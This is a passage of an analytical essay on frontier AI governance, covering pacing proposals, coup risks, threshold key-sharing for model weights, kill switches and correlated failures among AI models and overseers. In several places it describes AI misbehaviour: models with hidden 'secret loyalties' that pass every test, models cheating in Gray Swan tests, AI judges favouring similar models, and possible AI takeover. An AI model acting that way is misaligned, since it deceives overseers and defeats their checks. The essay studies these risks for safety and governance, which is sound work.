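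But the reward has to reach the least careful developer. A company that attracts customers because its models refuse less gains nothing from copying Anthropic, and recruits who care about safety may never apply there. The reward also goes to practices outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a published policy but can't easily judge how well a company protects its model weights. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is therefore good evidence that companies imitate each other's documents, but much weaker evidence that the least careful company is now careful enough.

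### Does the argument excuse racing?

Any developer can say that it must keep going because the others would. If all five say this, nobody slows down, and each can cite the others' behaviour as proof that it was right, as could the students who all chose 1.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

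Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, leads its rivals to copy its speed as well as its example. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei replies that a race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

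The example with three arrival dates shows what is right in each position. A developer in second place gains the world no time by pausing, so it can fairly say that its pause would be futile in that respect. The leader can't say this, because its pause gains time equal to its lead. The futility of pausing also doesn't justify going faster. A developer that overtakes the leader brings the dangerous date forward, and whatever its rivals learn from it brings their dates forward too. Anthropic accepts part of this in its first commitment, where it promises restraint when it is well ahead. The critics' complaint is strongest in a close race, because the policy promises least there.

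### Raising the floor

If the overall risk depends on the least restrained party, the remedy is a minimum standard that applies to everyone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the option of slowing down, not for an immediate pause, which is probably why so many people with different views could sign.

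The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary first step towards a common minimum. According to the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors could supply the evidence that conditional commitments need. But the accord doesn't bind companies that stay out, and hiring an auditor doesn't slow a company's AI development.

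Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and let the government block dangerous models. States could go further than the federal minimum, and companies would remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. The proposal resembles Varian's legal standard of due care, with inspections added.

He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing down to 85 km/h.

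The AI Futures Project has estimated what several measures would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
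| Cap of 15% on the computing power used to improve capabilities | About a year |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They explain that the delay is so small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

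A cap on research compute limits how much research a company can do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a company that spends 64% of its computing power on improving capabilities and would have to shift most of that to serving customers and to safety research. This would be easier for the company than shutting the machines down, because it could still sell what they produce. Larsen and Dean think a year of this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap, which takes effect immediately, with a waiting period, which has more effect in the long run.

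OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers agree not to cross common limits until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but consider it easier to evade than they would like. For example, a company could train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text poorly.

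Any common minimum is vulnerable to evasion, because one successful cheat can undo everyone else's restraint. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research requires auditors who can verify how companies use their computing power. Even a waiting period requires them, since a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored machines. Auditing would be easier with fewer developers. A single national project, which Forethought discusses, would have no domestic rivals to monitor, but it would still have foreign ones.

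An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, is simpler. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant research and notifies the others, which also pause until adequate precautions are in place. This removes the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. But it relies on developers reporting their own failed tests, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law unless a government backed it.

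How many developers have to hold back depends on how much time people need. Amodei, who considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The United States might gain much of that time on its own. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one, and argues that this would protect the country during a slowdown more than a few months' lead in research would.

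Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement with China, resuming slowly and only if the negotiations failed. His group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that would also delay superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind, so a limit imposed only by the United States could delay superintelligence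 by a year only if it slowed them as well. A delay of a decade would require every country with a capable developer to join the agreement.

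## Abuse by those in control, and requiring several parties to agree

A single project would have no domestic rivals to race against, but also none that could stop its leaders from abusing its models. Protection against theft doesn't prevent this abuse, because the head of the project, the president who commands it and its senior engineers already have access. They might use a powerful enough model to take over a country and then keep control of it permanently.

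### How rivals restrain a developer's leaders

This danger is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger. In their research note for Forethought, they argue that competition limits what a developer's leaders can do. Rival companies employ people who could recognise wrongdoing and would gain by exposing it. Competition also pushes each developer to sell its best models quickly, whereas the leaders of a single project could keep the best ones for themselves. A president has limited time and staff, so several companies would probably stay more independent of the government than one project would.

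Rules could reproduce some benefits of having several competing projects within a single project, by requiring it to publish its risk analyses, stay out of lobbying and the media business, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold. A project with enormous power could break its own rules without consequence, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses customers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralised project prepare response plans for emergencies, including "internal power grabs". Such plans are worth having, but the people carrying them out would work for the leaders they had to resist.

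Hadshar and Davidson only tentatively oppose a single Western project, and they think that how well the project or projects are run matters more than how many there are.

Exposing a plot is close to a best-shot problem, because one credible witness may be enough. If each of four rivals has an independent 20% chance of noticing that a developer has tampered with its model, the chance that at least one notices is 59%.

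But every additional developer adds a leader who might try to seize power. Suppose that one leader in twenty would try, and that the head of a single project would succeed half the time. The risk from a single project is then 2.5%. With five developers, there are five leaders who might try, so dividing the project lowers the risk only if each attempt's chance of success falls below about 10%. That seems likely if the five are evenly matched and watch each other closely, but not if one of them is far ahead.

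### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

Taking over a state normally requires the help of many people, and they can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

One route to abuse is open loyalty. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and obey whoever heads the institution, that person no longer has to persuade anyone to carry out orders. Another is secret loyalty, where insiders train a model that appears to serve everyone but serves them. It could behave normally in every test and pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. The last is exclusive access, where a small group keeps the most capable model to itself and sets a huge number of copies to work on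 hacking, weapons and strategy while nobody else has anything comparable.

Having several developers helps most against exclusive access, since rivals have capable models too. It helps somewhat against secret loyalty. If an army buys its AI from five developers, a loyalty hidden in one developer's model affects only part of the army. It does little against open loyalty, because a president could order all five companies' systems to obey him. To guard against that, the law should specify which orders military AI must refuse, however many developers there are.

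### Whether abuse is the larger danger

Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that the risk of AI takeover, or of spreading technologies that could end the world, could outweigh the risk from concentrated power. They doubt this, though they haven't modelled it. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimate.

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the reader thinks other AI catastrophes are. Suppose a merger would add three percentage points to the risk of a coup and cut the risk of all other AI catastrophes by a fifth. If the outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if the other risks exceed 15%. Hadshar and Davidson also question whether a merger would cut the other risks by a fifth, because they expect it to provoke China into racing harder.

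The two dangers may also be connected. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with a lot of power, and has few loyal people left to keep it under control. An unsafe system might then seize power for itself. In that case, preventing coups would also reduce the risk of loss of control.

Rivals may fail to restrain each other, too. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warns that even if several companies in several countries had equally capable AI, "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" might get together and run things as an oligarchy. If the companies race in secret, he expects few to survive, and those few might be able to destroy their competitors.

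Hadshar and Davidson suggest several ways to stop a leading developer from pulling too far ahead. A government could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Selling weights would keep rivals strong enough to compete, but more developers would then hold capable weights that thieves could steal.

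### Dividing a key instead of copying a model

Threshold control avoids this conflict by dividing authority among $n$ parties without giving each one a usable copy of the model. At least $k$ of them must agree before anyone can run, change or release it.

The best-known precedent is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In an American missile bunker, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule stops a rogue officer, but it doesn't restrain the president, who alone can order a launch. A developer that requires two engineers to approve any copying of the weights has the same problem if its chief executive can give orders to both. Preventing abuse by the leader requires at least some approvers whom the leader can't command or dismiss.

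Cryptographers can enforce such a rule with secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. A project encrypts its weights so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read them. Suppose the key is 7. The project draws the line $y = 7 + 3x$ and gives each party one point on it:

| Party | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

Any two parties can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses $x = 0$. One party alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross $x = 0$ at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one point reveals nothing about the key. To require three parties, the project uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a polynomial of degree $k-1$ gives a threshold of $k$ parties, and the project can hand out as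 many points as it likes.

Secret sharing protects a model in storage better than it protects one in use. When enough parties combine their shares of the key, whoever operates the computer has the whole key. That person could copy the unlocked weights and run them later without anyone's permission. Threshold control of a running model therefore requires either chips that unlock the weights internally without revealing them, or a way to run the model in pieces that no single party can assemble.

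### How many parties should have to agree

Suppose that an abuser independently has a probability $p$ of corrupting or coercing each party. The abuser succeeds if at least $k$ of the $n$ parties give in, which has the probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Legitimate use fails if too many parties are unavailable. When each is unavailable with probability $q$, the chance that fewer than $k$ can approve is

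$$\sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}.$$

With five parties, and 10% for both $p$ and $q$, the results are:

| Parties that must agree | Abuser gets control | Legitimate use blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single holder would have a 10% risk of each failure, so requiring three of five holders to agree makes each failure less than a tenth as likely.

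The best threshold depends on how bad abuse is compared with a blocked use. Requiring three of five parties to agree minimises the expected harm if abuse is up to nine times as bad. Beyond that, four of five is better, and requiring all five makes sense only if abuse is more than about 730 times as bad. That ratio is easy to believe for a model that could help someone seize a country, but not for a routine update that fixes a security flaw.

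Adding key-holders can reduce both the risk of abuse and the risk that legitimate use fails. If six of nine parties must agree, an abuser gets control 0.006% of the time, and legitimate use fails 0.8% of the time. By contrast, each new holder of a copy adds to the danger. The benefit of more key-holders depends on the parties failing independently, which allies with similar governments and the same suppliers may not do.

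A party can also be available but refuse to approve. If all five must approve, any one of them can demand money or concessions in return for its signature. A lower threshold weakens that party's bargaining position, because the others can go ahead without it.

A signature also doesn't help much if the party giving it can't tell what it is approving. Five governments could all authorise a model to which an engineer has given a secret loyalty. Key-holders therefore need their own experts and access to the training process, as well as a share of the key.

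### Starting should be harder than stopping

More parties should have to agree to start a model than to stop it, because a mistaken release may be impossible to undo, while a mistaken shutdown usually wastes some time and money.

Suppose four of five parties must approve starting the model, but any one can order a stop. An abuser can then start it only 0.046% of the time. In an emergency, a stop fails only if all five parties are unreachable, which happens 0.001% of the time. If a stop also needed four parties, it would fail 8.1% of the time.

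The drawback of letting any one party stop the model is that the most nervous party decides for everyone, much as the most optimistic party does under the unilateralist's curse. If each party has a 10% chance of ordering a needless stop in a given year, at least one will do so in 41% of years. Requiring two parties to agree reduces this to 8.1%, and a necessary stop would still fail only 0.046% of the time. Another option is to let any one party stop the model for three days, after which it restarts unless a majority votes to extend the stop.

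Once hospitals and power grids depend on a model, an enemy who obtained one party's stop key could do serious damage by shutting it down. This is a reason to require two parties to agree to a shutdown, or to keep a simpler backup model ready.

Some proposals would stop a model through licences that expire unless the parties renew them, so the number of parties needed to stop it depends on the number needed to renew. If $k$ of $n$ parties must renew, $n-k+1$ of them can stop the model by withholding approval. For example, if renewal needs three of five parties, a stop takes three refusals. For one refusal to be enough, renewal must be unanimous, but then a single unreachable party also stops the model. A separate stop command avoids this problem.

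### What engineers have proposed for chips and weights

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes threshold control, in which chips would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty ways of controlling AI through its hardware and gives threshold control the lowest of four ratings, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. Engineers still have to work out how to manage the keys, what to do when a party doesn't respond and how much delay the approvals would add. Governments would have to decide who gets to sign.

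Off-switches are somewhat closer. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each need a regularly renewed licence, and without it they make the chip fail. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts a chip's calculations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If off-switches took as long, work that began now would put them in wide use between 2032 and 2034. That could be too late, because Kokotajlo's median estimate, which he gave 80,000 Hours in July 2026, is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

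*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could test the model, but nobody could run it elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. Several parties might have to authorise a release. This would close the gap that secret sharing leaves, provided nobody can extract the weights from the chips.

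Parties could also divide the model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the weights. The protection this gives depends on how much computing power a party would need to reconstruct the rest from its own part. If it would need very little, a large part is nearly as good as a full copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an internationally monitored data centre could perform one small but essential step, such as running a single layer of the model. Inspectors would then have to watch only that centre. But a country that held every other layer might be able to train a replacement for the missing one.

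A more ambitious scheme would attach a tamper-resistant device to each AI chip to enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on training. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the device accepts new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, have signed them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that different kinds of change could need different approvers, so the threshold for starting could differ from the threshold for stopping.

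David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea, also wanted the rules to restrict future rules, so that even the signatories couldn't later vote away the protections against abuse. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), key parts of his vision are probably infeasible in early versions, for technical and political reasons.

### A rival model trained elsewhere

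Requiring several parties to agree reduces the risk of abuse only for the model the rule covers. Suppose three of five countries must agree before a model can be used, so that its risk of abuse is 0.86%. A sixth country then trains an equally dangerous model under one leader, with a 10% risk of abuse. The chance that somebody abuses at least one of the two models is 10.8%. If the five countries require unanimity instead, the total falls only to 10.0%.

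A treaty on keys therefore needs a way to control training outside the group. Chips with built-in rules would help for a while, but a country that can make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without them. The other parties would at least have time to respond.

### One project with several governments in charge

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a single project with shared keys. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the AI.

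The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that follow the rules without joining would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies that bought shares would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Under the draft treaty, the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

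America could therefore block any major decision but not make one by itself. The hardware safeguards are meant to work even if an American government stopped respecting the votes. Half of the computing power would be in other countries, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

Six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, although they could never win a vote without it. The project could correct this mismatch between the key rule and the voting rule by giving the United States extra shares of the key.

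America might also refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its data centres. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, suggested by Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would be easier for America to accept but would restrain it less, because it would keep its own chips if the partnership broke down.

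Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the voting shares should be fixed. If AI progress were fast enough, the first project to succeed could become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Countries might then be able to multiply their populations quickly, for example by creating digital citizens. Suppose two members have 100 million citizens each, and one of them adds 900 million. Under one person, one vote, its share of the votes would rise from 50% to 91%. Fixed shares prevent this, but each citizen of the larger country would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the smaller one. The essay recommends a temporary arrangement that the members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years.

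Forethought presents the design as unfinished, and its author has become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress will be fairly gradual and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. He also worries that the design could create bureaucracy and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would have.

### Many projects under a treaty

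AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It is a detailed scenario of a recommended course for governments, not a prediction. Under this course, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They pause for several years once AI matches the best human experts.

No single project would be in charge. Companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders, and each government would regulate its own companies while the other governments checked. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, so that outside experts and rivals could look for hidden biases and loyalties. Kokotajlo compares this to listing the ingredients on food. He prefers it to having auditors report only to a government, because that would require the public to trust both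 the auditors and the government.

The proposals differ most in what they divide:

| | Forethought's project | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains frontier models | One project | Several companies in several countries |
| Who sets the limits | Nine founders and other voting members | Mainly the United States and China |
| Who can stop the work | The leaders of every founding country | Each rival can destroy the other's newer data centres |
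| Protection against hidden loyalties | Member governments set the AI's values | Anyone can examine the training methods |

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says the two governments would enforce the deal by jointly controlling the supply of new chips and sending auditors to each other's data centres. The forecasters estimate that the governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Other countries would share the benefits but have almost no vote. The plan therefore spreads AI among many companies but leaves authority over the pace of development with two governments. Both would have to agree to raise the limit, a threshold of two out of two, and nobody else could block an increase they agreed on.

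Slowing down could also make a renewed race much faster than the original one if the deal fails, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, mentions that Davidson shares this worry about "dry tinder". To address it, Plan A would let each side destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. Each side would either hold kill switches for the other's data centres or be able to attack them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

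Those kill switches would do more to prevent aggression between countries than abuse within one. China might destroy American data centres if America broke the deal, but it would have little reason to do so if a president used AI against his own citizens. Under Forethought's plan, America's allies might care more about such abuse, though most of them rely on America for their defence. Within each country, Plan A relies on published research and competition between companies. Kokotajlo concedes that these would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He would add honest AI advisers for voters, limits on extremely persuasive AI, and payments to citizens to spread economic power.

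According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario's writers give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. The plan's final safeguard, around 2040, would be to give AI systems final authority over nuclear weapons and similar powers once people are confident that the systems are safe. The systems could then refuse an order to help with a coup, so a plotter would face the same obstacle as the Soviet plotters in 1991, unless someone had already built a secret loyalty into the systems.

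## When the parties fail together

Requiring three of five parties to agree reduces an abuser's chance of success from 10% to 0.86%, but only if the parties fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event makes several parties fail at once, can defeat any arrangement that relies on the parties to back each other up. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a system its designers had tripled for safety.

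Suppose that each of the five parties still fails 10% of the time, but that 2% of the time a common cause makes all five fail together. Each party's separate faults must then have a probability $p$ for which $0.02 + 0.98p = 0.10$, or about 8.2%. The chance that at least $k$ parties fail is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times P(\text{at least } k \text{ of 5 fail separately}).$$

| Parties that fail | Independent failures | With a 2% common cause |
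|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 41% | 36% |
| At least 2 | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| At least 3 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| At least 4 | 0.046% | 2.0% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both columns, but the common cause makes the parties more likely to fail together. If the parties hold copies and one failure is fatal, this lowers the risk slightly, because there are fewer occasions on which any party fails. If the parties hold keys and all five must fail, the common cause makes the risk about 2,000 times higher.

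Shared control is still safer than a single holder with a 10% risk, but requiring more parties to agree soon stops helping. If six of nine parties must agree, an abuser succeeds 2% of the time, compared with 0.006% if the parties failed independently. Reducing the risk from the common cause helps more. Halving it lowers the three-of-five risk from 2.5% to 1.5%, while halving the risk of every party's separate faults lowers it only to 2.1%.

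### Programs written separately

The 2% is invented, but software engineers have measured how often separate efforts fail together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will hardly ever be wrong.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment.

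In a million further cases, six of the programs never failed and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight failed together on two of those cases. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, some checked only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line.

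People can make the same mistakes without any contact because they find the same things difficult. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose two programs never fail on the easier half of all cases, and each independently fails on 20% of the harder half. They then fail together on 4% of the harder half, which is 2% of all cases. Each program fails on 10% of all cases, so if their failures were independent across all cases, they would fail together on only 1%.

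Knight and Leveson warned against generalising from one small program. They concluded that N-version programming might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI systems. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many contained the same geometrical error, regardless of language.

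Majority voting helped anyway. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting corrects for faults that only one program has, but not for faults that most of the group shares.

### AI models with the same blind spots

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But models from the same company matched even more often, and so did more accurate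 models, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models when it compared only models from different developers. It also found that an AI judge gives higher marks to models that make mistakes like its own. A developer that has a rival's model check its work may therefore get a less independent check than it expects. Both studies cover models that are now well behind the frontier, so the trend may have continued or reversed since.

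*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At the average correlation of 0.77, the mean of the three models' forecasts is about as accurate as the mean of 1.2 independent forecasts ($3/(1+2\times0.77) \approx 1.2$).

Some of the shared mistakes could hurt people. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across cultures, gave three leading models a picture of camphor cubes and a question in Tamil about whether the cubes were safe to eat. All three misidentified the poisonous camphor as sugar. On other questions, the models failed in very different ways.

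A shared mistake about camphor doesn't prove a shared tendency to escape control. In Gray Swan's tests, models cheated at rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%, so they clearly differ in some behaviour that matters for safety. But different rates don't make failures independent. A model that seldom cheats may do so only in situations where a model that cheats more often also cheats, which would make it a poor check on that model.

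Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much such overlaps reduce the benefit of voting. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. When the programs came from a single model, the figure was below 30%. If five key-holders also achieved only 44% of the possible gain, an abuser would get past a three-of-five rule about 6% of the time, compared with 0.86% if the key-holders failed independently.

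### What frontier developers share

Frontier developers train on much of the same public text, use variants of the same architecture and rely on similar feedback methods to shape their models' behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture shared more of their mistakes. Because of such similarities, one jailbreak could also work on several companies' models, or a training method that every company trusts could fail at all of them for the same reason.

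The companies also share suppliers. Most use Nvidia chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and Google's. A flaw in a widely used chip could expose several developers' weights. It could also defeat threshold control if all the parties relied on that chip to keep a model locked. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft serve competing developers, so an intruder in one provider's systems might reach more than one company's models.

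Software can be a common cause too. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) traces the failures that users reported with DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models largely to the same kinds of infrastructure and configuration faults. (These were faults in users' own installations, not at the developers.)

Staff move between companies and take their methods and assumptions with them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Developers also use some of the same outside evaluators. METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, and if one of its tests missed a danger, both could be wrongly reassured. There is little public evidence on how often these links would make several developers fail at once.

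Sharing a security tool can still be worthwhile. Suppose the tool cuts each party's separate risk of failure from 10% to 4%, but has a 2% chance of failing everywhere at once. If five parties hold copies, the chance that at least one fails drops from 41% to 20%. If five key-holders operate under a three-of-five rule, the chance that at least three fail rises from 0.86% to 2.1%. Companies that each guard a dangerous model should therefore share good security tools, while key-holders have reason to use different ones.

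### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out the three mechanisms behind Sagan's warning.

An extra part can bring down the whole system. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on one engine, and that on each flight every engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of starting a fire that destroys the aircraft. The risk of a crash is about 1% with one engine and 0.03% with two. A third engine doesn't help, and a fourth raises the risk to 0.04%. Similarly, one guard who secretly works for terrorists can defeat the whole system, and so can one key-holder who needs a full copy of a model to inspect it and then leaks the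 copy.

The second mechanism is shirking, in which guards relax because they expect their colleagues to be alert. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. For example, a developer might release a more dangerous model because it trusts outside evaluators to have found any serious problem.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the benefit of adding guards depends on the strength of these effects. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with cases where guards lose 15% or 5% of their remaining effectiveness with each addition. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

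| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the collapse to zero implausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, and argues that a larger force can better survive one traitor and has enough people to make guards work in pairs. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supports Sagan on infiltration. In it, shirking wastes guards and makes infiltration worse, but overcompensation doesn't backfire by itself. However, the simulation assumes that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, and this assumption makes problems much more likely.

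Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives shirking from incentives. Each of $n$ guards misses an error with probability $\pi$, and being more careful costs more effort, $c(\pi)$. If they all miss the error, the system crashes and each guard pays a penalty $B$. When an error exists with probability $\pi_0$, each guard chooses $\pi$ so that

$$\pi_0\pi^{n-1}B = -c'(\pi).$$

The left side is the benefit of a little more care. It includes $\pi^{n-1}$, the chance that all the other guards miss the error, so each added guard makes care less worthwhile. Suppose the cost of care is proportional to $1/\pi - 1$ and a lone guard would miss 10% of errors. With five guards, each misses 46% of errors, and 2.2% get past all five. If each had stayed as careful as the lone guard, only 0.001% would get past all five.

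Five guards are still better than one in this example. Cheng shows that adding guards makes a crash less likely only if $|\pi c''(\pi)/c'(\pi)| > 1$, which means the effort a guard saves by relaxing must shrink quickly as he relaxes further. In the example the value is 2. At 1, the number of guards makes no difference, and below 1, extra guards make a crash more likely.

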